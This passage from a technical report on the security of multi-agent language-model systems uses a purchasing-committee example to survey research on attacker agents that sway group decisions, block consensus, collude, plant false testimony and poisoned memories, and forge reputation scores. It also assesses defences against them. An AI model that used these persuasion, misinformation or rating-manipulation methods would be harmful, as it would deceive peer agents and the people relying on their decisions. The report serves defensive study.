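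They measured the fit with R², which is 1 when a formula reproduces the data perfectly. They also fitted the parameters to the discussion up to round seven and used them to predict the last three rounds.

| Language model | R² over all rounds: CommonsenseQA / ToolBench | R² for predicted rounds 8–10: CommonsenseQA / ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.981 / 0.982 | 0.966 / 0.962 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.973 / 0.978 | 0.965 / 0.968 |
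| GPT-5 mini | 0.972 / 0.976 | 0.945 / 0.945 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.956 / 0.947 | 0.927 / 0.903 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.927 / 0.944 | 0.857 / 0.899 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.853 / 0.851 | 0.772 / 0.766 |

This is a close fit for such a simple formula, but the prompts probably helped. Highly agreeable agents were instructed to shift their beliefs by 70–80% when a peer gave any reasoning, moderately agreeable agents by 30–40% when a peer exposed a real gap, and the least agreeable by at most 2–5% even when a peer proved them wrong. Agents that follow such instructions will behave somewhat like a weighted average, but agents with ordinary instructions might not.

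The predictions may also have been easier than they look. Abedini and colleagues note that views usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round seven might have done well too. A harder test would be to predict a whole discussion from parameters measured in earlier ones.

The attack results are better evidence for the model's main claim, that position matters. Abedini and colleagues gave one of six agents a randomly chosen wrong answer to defend. They used questions that the agents had all got right by the end of a discussion without an attacker, and counted how often honest agents abandoned a correct initial answer. On average, the attacker succeeded 65% of the time as a hub, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% as a leaf, which is the order the formulas predict.

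With the traits invented for the committee, the formulas would put a lone attacker's share of the honest agents' views at 74%, 36% and 21% in a group of six agents. These figures are close to the measured rates partly by luck, because a share of a view and a rate of changed answers are different quantities, and the experiments mixed agents with different traits.

### Preventing agreement

The formula describes an attacker that wants a particular outcome. If an attacker instead wants to stop the group from reaching any outcome, holding one position won't work if its peers are agreeable, because they will converge on that position.

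Sun and colleagues tested this kind of blocking in the number game described earlier. Three honest GPT-4o agents had prompts that made them stubborn, suggestible or neutral. The fourth agent was either another neutral agent or one of two attackers. The first attacker had a prompt telling it to prevent consensus while appearing cooperative. For the second, Sun and colleagues recorded 1,000 games and trained a small neural network to imitate how honest agents moved. They then used this network to train an attacker by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The trained attacker learned only which number to choose each round, because the rest of its message was fixed.

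The prompted attacker cut the consensus rate from 95% to 86%, and the trained attacker cut it to 83%. Each rate comes from 500 games, 50 for each of ten mixtures of personalities. If the games are independent, the prompted attacker's effect is far too large to be chance. The difference between the two attackers is 2.6 points before rounding, with a standard error of about 2.3, so it may be noise.

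The results for particular mixtures varied widely.

| Honest agents | No attacker | Prompted attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggestible | 96% | 72% | 82% |
| Three stubborn | 90% | 88% | 80% |
| Two stubborn, one suggestible | 96% | 92% | 70% |
| Two stubborn, one neutral | 82% | 92% | 96% |

In the last row, the honest agents agreed more often with an attacker present. With only 50 games per figure, chance could explain this, or the attacker may have given them a convenient number to agree on. Either way, a defender should be cautious about applying the overall averages to a group with different members. The task was also very simple, and agreeing on any number counted as success. A purchasing committee has reasons to prefer one supplier, which could make it harder or easier to divide.

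### Several agents with the same message

*Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025) tests an attack by several colluding agents on a single honest one. The honest agent, acting as a doctor, answers a patient's question after the colluding assistants all recommend the same wrong treatment and cite vague safety concerns. With four colluding assistants and 50 questions about common medicines, the attack succeeded 98–100% of the time, depending on the doctor's instructions.

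That range overstates how persuasive the assistants were. One version of the doctor followed a script that made it accept any recommendation shared by more than three assistants, so its 100% failure rate resulted from the design. Another had instructions to respect the majority. The third was free to reason independently but failed on 98% of questions, partly because Bashir and colleagues counted any departure from the reference answer as a successful attack, including a wrong dose of the right medicine. In a preliminary test on single questions, this third version failed even with two assistants, while the other two did not. The experiment did not include a doctor without hostile advisers for comparison, so some of the errors may have had nothing to do with collusion.

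The study exposes a gap in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Because trust weights add up to 1, two advisers with identical views move an agent's opinion exactly as far as six would, if the agent hears from nobody else. A real language model might be swayed more by six. Bashir and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance and did not test a full range of group sizes, so their results cannot show how much more persuasive a view becomes when more advisers repeat it.

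*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) shows that the number of persistent agents can matter in larger populations. The researchers paired agents at random and rewarded them for naming the same letter. Most populations had 24 agents, which remembered only their last few games. Once everyone had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always named another. The whole population switched if these committed agents reached a critical mass, and otherwise stayed mixed.

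The critical mass ranged from 2% of the population for Llama 3 70B to 67% for Llama 2 70B. It depended heavily on which letter the committed agents promoted. Populations starting from scratch usually converged on "strong" letters, which were harder to displace. Llama 3.1 70B populations abandoned the weak letter without any committed agents.

Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed these preferences. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose the strong letter 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third game they chose it 56.3% of the time, and that share kept rising as they met more agents that had already used it.

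An agent that had just matched its partner nearly always repeated its choice, and one that had failed to match nearly always switched. This can produce sudden changes, unlike the smooth averaging in the formula. The game also had no right answer, since any letter worked if both agents named it. The critical masses therefore cannot be converted into a number of insiders for the committee, but they suggest that an attacker needs fewer insiders to promote an option the agents already lean towards. A defender should test a group with attackers on each side of a decision, because one side may be much easier to promote than the other.

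### Whether a larger group is safer

In a fully connected group with equal trust weights, each added honest agent reduces the attacker's weight, which approaches zero as the group grows. When Abedini and colleagues increased groups from four to eight agents, attack success generally fell, as expected, though it fell less when the attacker was a hub.

An earlier experiment had less reassuring results. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran debates on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The standard debate had three agents and three rounds, and one agent, the adversary, was assigned to persuade the others of a wrong answer. They also tried groups of two to six agents on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Larger groups were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell by a similar proportion from round to round.

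Some of the overall improvement has little to do with resisting persuasion. The adversary had one vote in every group, so it controlled half the votes in a group of two and a sixth in a group of six. Larger groups can also be more accurate without an attacker. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for debating agents, increasing the group from two to six agents raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on mathematics problems and from 66.6% to 70.2% on visual ones, though accuracy fell at some sizes in between. The fall in accuracy during a debate is a better measure of persuasion.

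At first sight, that fall contradicts the Friedkin–Johnsen model. With the committee's traits and equal weights, enlarging a group from three to six agents should cut the attacker's eventual share of the honest agents' views from 58% to 36%. However, in a fully connected group this share depends only on ψ and the attacker's trust weight:

attacker's share of honest views = ψ*w* / (1 − ψ(1 − *w*))

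Because the group's size does not appear in the formula, adding agents helps only if it lowers *w*. If a persuasive attacker gets the same attention however many others are speaking, it will move each honest agent just as far. The table compares the two cases, again with ψ at 0.74, and includes the attacker's own view in the average.

| Number of agents | Fully connected, equal weights | Fully connected, attacker keeps a weight of 0.3 | Attacker is the hub |
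|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 42% | 53% | 77% |
| 15 | 22% | 49% | 75% |
| 31 | 11% | 47% | 75% |

If the attacker keeps a weight above about 0.36, its share stays above half no matter how many honest agents join. The finding by Amayuelas and colleagues therefore conflicts with the assumption of equal weights, but not necessarily with the model. Unequal trust weights are only a plausible explanation, because the study did not measure them.

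There is separate evidence that real agents do not weigh each other equally. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three different models discuss photographs of plants, with no attacker. When changing its verdict, Qwen-VL cited GPT-4.1's reasoning 882 times, while Grok-4.20-Fast cited it 17 times. Qwen-VL also cited Grok 324 times, although Grok was among the least accurate of the three and revised its own verdicts in 1.3% of cases. An agent's stated reason for changing its verdict may not be the real one, and these counts depend on how often the agents disagreed. Even so, differences this large make equal weights a poor default for a group that mixes models.

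More rounds do not seem to help either. When Amayuelas and colleagues extended debates to up to nine rounds, agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back. *MADBench* (2026), a security benchmark for debating agents, found roughly the same rate of successful attacks with one, two or three rounds. With the committee's traits, the Friedkin–Johnsen model would predict a rise in the attacker's share of honest agents' views from 9% to 21% over three rounds. The mismatch may be a failure of the model, although beliefs can shift gradually without changing any answers until they cross a threshold.

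*MADBench* also found that attacks on a group's answer succeeded 28% of the time, while attacks that asked for an unauthorised read succeeded 100% of the time and those that asked for an unauthorised write succeeded 96% of the time. A group that resists a bad argument may still carry out a bad request, so an estimate of how far an attacker can shift the group's views is a poor guide to what the attacker could do through the chair agent's tools.

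The choice of language model made more difference than group size or the number of rounds. In the standard debates, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points between the first and last rounds. GPT-4o's change in accuracy ranged from a 6-point fall to a 9-point rise, and its agreement with the adversary fell on all four tests. The formula does not easily account for the GPT-4o results, because with equal weights, discussion can only move the honest agents' average view towards the attacker. The GPT-4o agents may have given better arguments more weight, which a fixed trust weight cannot represent.

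Better arguments can also help the attacker. Amayuelas and colleagues had a GPT-4o adversary draft several arguments and use the one that a second model ranked highest. Accuracy on TruthfulQA then fell by 5 points, whereas it had risen by 2.6 points without this step. A trust weight measured against a weak persuader could therefore be too low for a strong one.

### Measuring influence in a particular group

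The committee's owner can measure stubbornness, retention and trust weights instead of guessing them. The owner asks an agent for its probabilities on a past decision, shows it messages from scripted peers who all share a view different from the agent's, and asks again after each round. The owner then divides the agent's movement by the initial distance between its view and theirs. This ratio equals (1 − γ)(1 − α) after one round and ψ once the agent has stopped moving.

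If the two results are 0.56 and 0.74, stubbornness is 0.56 × (1 − 0.74) / 0.74, or about 0.2. Retention is then 1 − 0.56 / 0.8, or 0.3. An agent that keeps moving towards its peers' view without settling short of it has little or no stubbornness, even if it moves slowly.

The owner can measure the trust weight an agent gives one peer by having that peer dissent while the other peers share the agent's initial view. Suppose the agent and five of its peers give Birch a 20% probability, and the sixth peer gives it 100%. If the agent weighs all its peers equally, it should move to about 27% after one round. If it moves to 33%, the dissenter's weight is about 0.3, which is above the committee's 0.255 threshold. The owner should repeat the test with the dissenter in every seat, using both strong and weak arguments, and check that the agents vote in line with the probabilities they report.

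The trust-adaptive defence that Abedini and colleagues propose works by lowering the weights of unreliable agents, so it depends on judging them correctly.

None of these measurements shows whether the agents' initial views are correct. An attacker who corrupts a fact that the research or reference agent supplies can shift every initial view before the discussion starts, and the honest agents' stubbornness will then keep them on the wrong answer.

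## Tracing false information through a group

A group divides up the reading so that its members do not repeat the same work. In the committee, five of the seven agents rely on testimony from the research and reference agents, meaning reports of facts they have not seen for themselves. The cost agent could check a report only by reading the documents again, which would undo the benefit of dividing the work.

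An agent that cannot check a report has to judge it by indirect signs, such as whether it fits the other reports and how many peers repeat it. These signs work well when errors are independent, but they become misleading when an attacker gets one false report accepted early, because honest agents then build on it and repeat it.

### One liar among five witnesses

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage a single false witness can do. They built 120 short stories in which an object moves several times and five agents must work out where it ended up. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, then back to the pantry. No agent sees all three moves. Hannah and Lucas see the last one, but Lucas cannot tell that it was the last. The four agents other than Hannah can still find the answer by combining what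 they saw.

The agents vote privately five times: once on their own observations, once after reading everyone's testimony, and once after each of three rounds of public discussion. They may vote "unknown". Yan and colleagues ran each story twice with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, using one model for all five agents. In one run every agent was honest. In the other, one of the two witnesses to the last move lied, always in favour of the object's second-to-last location. The lies took three forms, with 40 stories for each:

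- **An invented event.** Hannah claims that the turnip went back to the green bottle after reaching the pantry.
- **False coverage.** The liar invents no move but claims to have watched for longer than it did, so that an old sighting looks like the latest one.
- **A misdated source.** The liar passes on a genuine earlier message as if it had arrived after the last move.

The table gives the final votes of the four agents other than the liar. For the honest runs, it leaves out the same agent. A majority means at least three of the four. Each column covers 360 runs.

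| Final result | All agents honest | One liar |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.50% | 14.17% |
| Majority for the liar's location | 4.44% | 43.33% |
| Majority for some other location | 0.56% | 0.28% |
| No majority, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.50% | 42.22% |

When the liar prevented a correct majority, the group was about as likely to be undecided as to adopt the lie. Invented events did the most damage, false coverage mainly left groups undecided, and groups recovered most often from misdated sources. The liar made correct majorities much less common with all three models. Grok-4.5 had the best results when all agents were honest and the worst with a liar, largely because its agents voted "unknown" more often.

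The undecided groups may have done better than the table suggests. Yan and colleagues designed each deceptive story to fit two consistent histories, one in which the liar is unreliable and one in which the honest witness is. The agents knew from the instructions that one participant might be unreliable, but not which one. An agent that had not seen the last move could hardly tell the two histories apart, so "unknown" was arguably the right answer. The 43.33% of groups that settled on the liar's location had less justification for their answer.

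About 85% of the final gap in correct majorities had already appeared when the agents voted after reading the testimony, before any discussion. Discussion then strengthened whichever account was ahead. It raised correct majorities by 10.83 percentage points in the honest runs and majorities for the lie by 15.83 points in the other runs. Limiting the number of discussion rounds, which can slow a stubborn speaker's influence, would therefore have prevented little of the gap.

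The three agents that had not seen the last move mentioned the two witnesses about equally often. But by the end they endorsed the liar's location in 70.7% of their statements and the honest witness's in only 25.4%. The design of the stories may partly explain this. In every story, one or two honest agents had last seen the object where the liar claimed it was, so their truthful but outdated sightings seemed to confirm the lie. A real attacker could also choose a lie that outdated sightings seem to confirm.

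Yan and colleagues set reasoning effort to low for GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5 and switched reasoning off for DeepSeek-v4-pro. More reasoning could well help the models put events in order and spot contradictions, so the figures may understate what they can do. But it could also reduce votes for the lie without helping the agents recover the truth, since they cannot tell from the reports alone who is lying. The experiment also leaves open whether groups that mix models would do better.

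### The lie continues without the liar

Yan and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.5, but made the witness leave after testifying. The remaining four agents reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 stories when the witness had said nothing useful, but in only 37 when it had lied. The results after a lie closely resembled those with the liar present throughout. In the last round, 273 honest agents still mentioned the false testimony, and 197 of them endorsed its conclusion.

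A stubborn agent has to keep talking to pull a group towards its view, but an agent that gives the group false information may need to speak only once. Removing the source of the false information partway through a discussion therefore leaves much of the harm in place.

To trace how the false testimony spread, Yan and colleagues counted the steps between each message and the testimony behind it. A message that cites a witness is one step away, and a message that cites that message is two steps away. Among agents relying only on the false testimony, the average distance grew from 1.00 to 2.66 steps over three rounds, as they increasingly cited one another. Among agents relying only on the true testimony, it reached 1.33.

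Adding neutral observers reduced wrong decisions but did not produce more correct ones. Three observers with no information of their own read the finished discussions and reached 32 correct majorities and 18 wrong ones, compared with 31 correct and 51 wrong among the participants. When observers joined the discussion instead, wrong majorities across the whole group fell by 90%, but correct majorities also fell.

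This trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong decision does more harm than a delay. It would help the committee against Birch, but observers who spread doubt could also cause the deadlock that renews Alder's contract.

### How one report becomes four sources

Suppose Birch's seller plants a web page claiming that Birch passed an outside security audit. The research agent finds the page and reports the claim. The other agents have no reason to doubt it, and each works out what it means for its own area.

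| When | Agent | What it tells the others | Where it got the audit claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | Research | Birch passed an outside security audit | The seller's page |
| First round | Security | The audit settles my main concern | Research agent |
| Second round | Legal | The audit meets our data-protection rules | Research and security agents |
| Second round | Cost | Birch saves us the price of our own audit | Security agent |

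By the vote, the integration agent has heard four specialists treat the audit as a fact. Their statements differ in wording and purpose, so they do not look like copies. None of these agents lied, and each made a reasonable inference from what it had heard.

The last column is a simple provenance record, which shows where a claim came from and who passed it on. Every row traces back to the same page, so the committee's only source for the audit is the product's seller.

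The difference strongly affects how confident the committee should be. Suppose the integration agent starts with a 50% probability that Birch passed, and each independent source is four times as likely to report a pass if Birch passed as if it failed. One such source raises the probability to 80%, and four raise it to 4⁴ / (4⁴ + 1), or 99.6%. The probability should stay at 80% if three of the four merely repeat the first, and at 50% if the first is a seller that would claim a pass either way.

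Many language models do not make this correction. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave twelve models sets of five web pages about invented people and places, so that the models could not already know the answers. In 100 sets, all five pages ultimately relied on the same weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29–96% of these sets. The other five did so in at most 5%, and still accepted 79–100% of the claims backed by independent records.

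When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and varied only which pages cited which, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus responded strongly to a shared origin. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, which had done well before, now accepted most of the claims that had a single source. They had apparently responded more to the origin's admission of weakness than to the pattern of citations, and a forged audit page would contain no such admission.

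Repetition can also sustain a false belief after an agent has adopted it. In a meeting-scheduling task from *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), hostile agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. The researchers retested 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim. With the full conversation, the agents gave the false answer 58% of the time and the correct answer 18% of the time. After the researchers removed the messages that contributed most to the false answer, it fell to 2% and correct answers rose to 80%.

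Agents can reach a false conclusion from true reports. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested agents that read a shared feed and could draw unsupported connections between the items. They accepted the resulting rumour more than half the time, whether they took a majority vote or a judge with access to the original material reviewed their reports. A provenance record therefore has to show which connections the agents added, because every underlying item may be true.

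### False claims in stored memories

Researchers noticed early that honest agents can carry false information. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) altered the attacking agent's underlying model so that it held a false fact and tended to support its answers with detailed evidence. The attacker then joined a chat with four honest agents, and all five had the same harmless instructions. After three rounds, the honest agents gave the false answer 38–51% of the time on one set of 1,000 facts and 22–43% on another.

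Invented evidence made agents much more likely to accept false answers. One of the models, Vicuna 7B, accepted a false answer 48% of the time without support and 87% of the time with made-up evidence. In a test with the same model, enlarging the chat from five agents to ten reduced the spread of false information from 42% to 29%. The alteration barely changed the models' scores on a general knowledge test, so checking an agent's ability before admitting it would not have exposed the alteration.

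Ju and colleagues also let honest agents save the chats and search them later. Even after the attacker was gone and the conversation had ended, these agents gave the false answer in 27–51% of cases on the first set of facts. The models are now old and had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to current ones. False information can still spread this way, though, because many agents save notes for later use. If the committee stores its minutes, next year's committee could find "Birch passed its audit" in the company's own files, with no trace of the seller's page.

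More recent agents can store harmful material even after recognising it. *Ces agents IA repèrent le piège… puis tombent quand même dedans* (Adrien, 2026), a news report for the French site Techno-Science, describes eight simulated worlds, each running ten agents for 16 days. Researchers planted malicious instructions and false information, and exposed some agents' private memories to others. Some agents identified the malicious content and warned their neighbours, but kept interacting with the content themselves. In one case, agents visited a malicious address stored in their memories about 46 hours after the attack.

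In every world that received false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking it. Adrien does not report how common these failures were. Even so, a defender should not treat an agent's warning as proof that the agent itself will avoid the danger, and a test that ends immediately after an attack may miss the harm.

### Honest mistakes and coordinated lies

A false claim can enter a group through an agent that has read a misleading page. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a misleading passage to one, two or three members of a three-agent group. None of the agents was trying to deceive anyone. They compared each debate with a majority vote among three agents that had read the same material but did not talk to each other.

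With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote, and on questions of moral judgement it was worse for all three models tested. The groups appeared resistant because two of their agents had not read the passage. With two or three misinformed agents, debate often helped, and accuracy was up to 24 percentage points higher than with the silent vote when the debaters also decided by voting.

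Becker and colleagues found no sign that agents were more likely to adopt an answer from a misinformed peer than from any other peer that disagreed with them. Misinformed agents had more influence mainly because they disagreed more often. This seems to conflict with Yan and colleagues' finding that agents took up false testimony more readily, but the tasks differed. Becker's agents could answer from their own knowledge, while agents in the turnip story could learn what they had missed only from each other. A purchasing committee that relies on private documents is closer to the turnip story.

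The evidence on speaking order is inconsistent. In Becker's debates, other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when that agent spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first. In the older experiment by Ju and colleagues, speaking last was the attacker's weakest position with two of the three models. The committee's owner should test different orders before relying on one.

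Lying agents can do more harm by coordinating, though how much more varies. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared attackers that worked separately with attackers that read their allies' messages and then either endorsed them or added a new argument. The table shows how often the groups still answered correctly, averaged over tests of general knowledge, everyday reasoning and logic.

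| Model | Independent liars | Coordinated liars |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 59.4% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 29.5% | 17.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Average | 35.7% | 30.3% |

Most of the difference comes from GPT-5-Nano, because GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was already too low to fall much further. Attackers with the same goal may also reinforce one another without coordinating, so a defender who searches only for secret messages between them could miss most of the harm.

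### Measuring how a claim spreads

Some researchers describe the spread of false claims with the reproduction number, *R*, which epidemiologists use for diseases. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) defines it as the average number of other agents that one infected agent infects. If *R* is 0.8, one case leads to an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five, cases in total before the claim dies out. If *R* is above 1, the claim keeps spreading until few agents remain to convince.

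*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) estimated *R* for groups of six agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The estimate is the sum of the modelled probabilities that agents adopt each other's false claims, divided by the number of agents. Jamshidi also measured amplification, which is the rate of false claims in the last of five rounds divided by the rate in the first. These figures are for groups under attack without a defence.

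| Who hears whom | *R* | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ring: each agent hears its neighbours | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| Fully connected | 1.13 | 1.37 |
| A few highly connected hubs | 1.21 | 1.45 |

In the ring, *R* was below 1, yet the rate of false claims still rose by 18%, possibly because agents kept producing new false claims while the old ones faded. The estimate of *R* is also an average of modelled probabilities, not a count of actual transmissions. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a general benchmark cannot supply *R* and that owners must estimate it for each deployment.

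An average can also hide which agents spread the most false information. *Share-Borne AI Virus* studied planted content passing between agents' memories, which is a different attack from false testimony. Among agents infected by the 30th time step, 43% infected nobody, and the most infectious fifth caused 62% of later infections. In the committee, a false claim from the research agent reaches all six peers at once, so checking that agent's reports is more useful than calculating *R*. *R* is better suited to a large market, where a claim needs many steps to reach most buyers.

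### Checking whether sources are independent

The most direct remedy is to count the original sources of a claim instead of the agents repeating it. Jiao and colleagues found that showing a model the links between its sources is not enough. They gave the model with the worst record a map of which pages cited which, and it still presented 22 of 30 weak claims as established. When they also told it what to conclude from the map, it presented none of them as established.

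A correct conclusion can get lost when one agent summarises it for another. GPT-4o correctly judged the origin in 97 of 100 weak cases when asked directly. But when the next agent received only GPT-4o's written summary, it called the claim established in 76 of 100 answers. Attaching GPT-4o's judgement as a separate label cut this to 3. In another test with correct labels, four cheaper models accepted none of 400 weak claims and all 384 well-supported ones.

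The committee could therefore have one capable model trace each important claim and attach a label such as "one source, controlled by the seller". Attackers would then have a strong reason to target that model, because the others would probably follow a wrong label as readily as a correct one. Even with labels, if Birch's seller plants four pages that do not cite each other, the record will list four origins until someone finds out who controls them.

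Keeping the record attached to a claim can also stop the claim's meaning from changing. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed unproven claims through chains of five small models, with each model summarising the claim for the next. A chain of five different models preserved the original meaning of 31% of claims, while chains that repeated one model preserved 63%. Single-model chains preserved 97% when each model received a structured record of the claim's source, evidence and history.

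These records did not make the claims any truer, because Cao and Dou introduced no new evidence at any stage. A perfectly preserved falsehood counted as a success. The models also failed to reproduce the full record in 6–16% of outputs, depending on the stage. If those failures were independent, only about 60% of claims would keep a complete record through all five stages. Ordinary software, rather than a model, should therefore copy the record. A digital signature can then show who sent a report, though not whether the report is true.

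### Correcting false claims

A short warning sometimes helps agents resist false information. Becker and colleagues added one sentence telling agents that the supplied information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, this raised accuracy under voting by up to 18 percentage points. The warning did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims immediately before the vote never raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, perhaps because the others had already committed to an answer.

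Other systems rewrite false messages before they spread. Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of agents on 108 realistic tasks. Planted misinformation reduced their success rate from 87.47% to 67.70%. The paper's defence, ARGUS, places a correcting agent on the most important communication channels and improved success under attack by about 10%.

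Luo and colleagues propose a finer check called STAR. A language model examines each message sentence by sentence, adds corrections, and excludes agents with too many errors from the final vote. Against coordinated liars, STAR raised the average share of correct answers from 30.3% to 69.6%. Some of this gain came from the corrections, but some may have come from removing hostile votes, so the effect of correction alone is unclear.

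Both defences work best when the correcting model already knows the truth. Li and colleagues define misinformation as content that contradicts knowledge stored in a model, and STAR's tests use questions that a capable model could work out. Neither condition holds for Birch's audit. A model that has never heard of the audit can only guess from the wording, and it might "correct" a true but surprising report. Settling the question requires contacting the named auditor at an address that did not come from the seller's page.

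### Recording why an agent changed its mind

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader remedy. Each agent would keep an explicit list of the claims it relies on, with the evidence for each. Before an agent changed a claim, a component called a cognitive firewall would check the new evidence and could limit or reject the change if the support was weak. It would also check whether sources that agree are independent, which addresses the false agreement in the supplier example.

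This is still largely a design. It assumes that software can tell when a piece of text supports a claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracking in agents, says that reliably tracking meaning through summaries, memories and messages is an unsolved problem. Li, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their firewall could reject sound updates. An attacker might exploit that by making accurate bad news about Birch look poorly supported.

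The committee can use a simpler version without waiting for the full design. Whenever an agent changes its preferred supplier, it logs the claim that changed its mind and the original document behind that claim. In the example, the log would show the security, legal and cost agents all moving towards Birch because of one page that only the research agent had opened. The chair could then delay the vote until the auditor replies. The log would also help clear false beliefs after a decision, since it shows which conclusions to revisit if the audit turns out to be fake. But the agents would be reporting their own reasons, and they may leave out what actually changed their preference.

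## Checking whether trust scores can be bought or forged

The committee receives a reputation score only as a number. The reference agent reports that Birch scores 90 out of 100, but the other six agents cannot see who rated Birch or whether those raters ever used its software.

A rating service collects ratings after transactions and combines them into a score. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina describe how eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other, then added up each member's ratings from the past six months. The committee's rating service averages ratings instead. Both methods give every rating the same weight, which leaves them open to several attacks.

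| Attack | Example |
|---|---|
| Praising oneself through Sybil identities | Birch's seller invents twelve customers, and each rates Birch 100 |
| Mutual praise | The sellers of Birch and Dogwood buy trials of each other's software and rate them 100 |
| Slandering a rival | Birch's seller invents six customers, and each rates Cedar 0 |
| Dropping a bad identity | A supplier with a score of 20 closes its account and registers under a new name |

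Suppose Birch has six real customers, whose ratings average 70. Twelve fake ratings of 100 raise its score to (6 × 70 + 12 × 100) / 18, or 90. In general, raising the average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target τ takes *n*(τ − *m*) / (100 − τ) ratings of 100.

Slander can take fewer fake ratings than inflating a score. Cedar has an average of 88 from twenty real customers, but six fake ratings of 0 pull it below 68. A 0 is 88 points from Cedar's average, while a 100 is only 30 points from Birch's.

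Mutual praise is hard to tell apart from ordinary goodwill. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites an analysis of eBay that found feedback to be overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal. Members may return praise out of politeness or avoid criticism for fear of retaliation.

A cheating agent gains by switching to a new identity whenever newcomers start with a higher score than its own. Some systems therefore start everyone at the lowest score, which treats honest newcomers like returning cheats. An agent can also earn its score honestly and abuse it later, and checking the raters would not reveal this.

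### Weighting ratings by the rater's own standing

EigenTrust gives more weight to ratings from agents that others trust. Kamvar and colleagues designed it for file-sharing networks in which some members passed off fake files as real, but the method works for any agents that rate each other.

Each agent *i* counts its satisfactory transactions with agent *j* and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, which gives *s*ᵢⱼ. It then turns these totals into shares of trust:

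*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0)

The shares an agent gives add up to 1, so an attacker gains nothing by awarding an accomplice a million points. The system then calculates an overall score for each agent by adding up the shares it receives, each multiplied by the giver's score. Because the givers' scores depend on other scores, the system starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, this took fewer than ten rounds.

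One way to picture the result is an inspector who keeps moving from agent to agent, choosing each next stop according to the current agent's shares of trust. An agent's score is the fraction of time the inspector spends with it. If two colluding agents trust only each other, an inspector who reaches one of them never gets out. EigenTrust therefore sends the inspector back to a pre-trusted member with probability *a* at every step:

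*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *ap*ⱼ

Here *t*ⱼ is the score of agent *j*, and *p*ⱼ is its share of the trust that the system's designers assign in advance. The whole calculation depends on these pre-trusted members.

A network of four agents shows why the anchor matters. An auditor's agent gives all its trust to a buyer's agent. The buyer's agent gives 90% of its trust to the auditor's agent and 10% to Shell 1, which once did a small job well. Shell 1 and Shell 2 belong to one attacker and trust only each other. The table gives the final scores, with *a* at 0.2 in the anchored cases.

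| Anchor | Auditor | Buyer | The two shells together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The auditor | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Shell 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Without an anchor, trust flows to the shells through the buyer's one good rating and never flows back. If all four agents start with equal scores, the shells hold 70% of the trust after ten rounds and eventually all of it. Anchoring the system in the auditor keeps most of the trust with the honest agents. Anchoring it in one of the shells is as bad as having no anchor, so whoever picks the pre-trusted members can decide the result. Kamvar and colleagues suggest picking very few, such as the network's designers.

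The EigenTrust paper reports a test on a simulated file-sharing network in which 40% of the members colluded. When members chose sources at random, around 87% of downloads were fake. With EigenTrust, around 10% were, compared with 5% from honest mistakes alone. The simulation assumed that the system calculated the scores correctly. In the proposed design, several members calculate each score and the system takes the majority result. A colluding group with more than 40% of the network could corrupt that result.

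EigenTrust also limits slander. It counts a negative total as zero, so the worst a slanderer can do is give its rival no trust. But this means the formula treats an agent with a terrible record the same as one that nobody has met. Scores are also relative, so if every supplier is mediocre, the least bad one still looks highly trusted.

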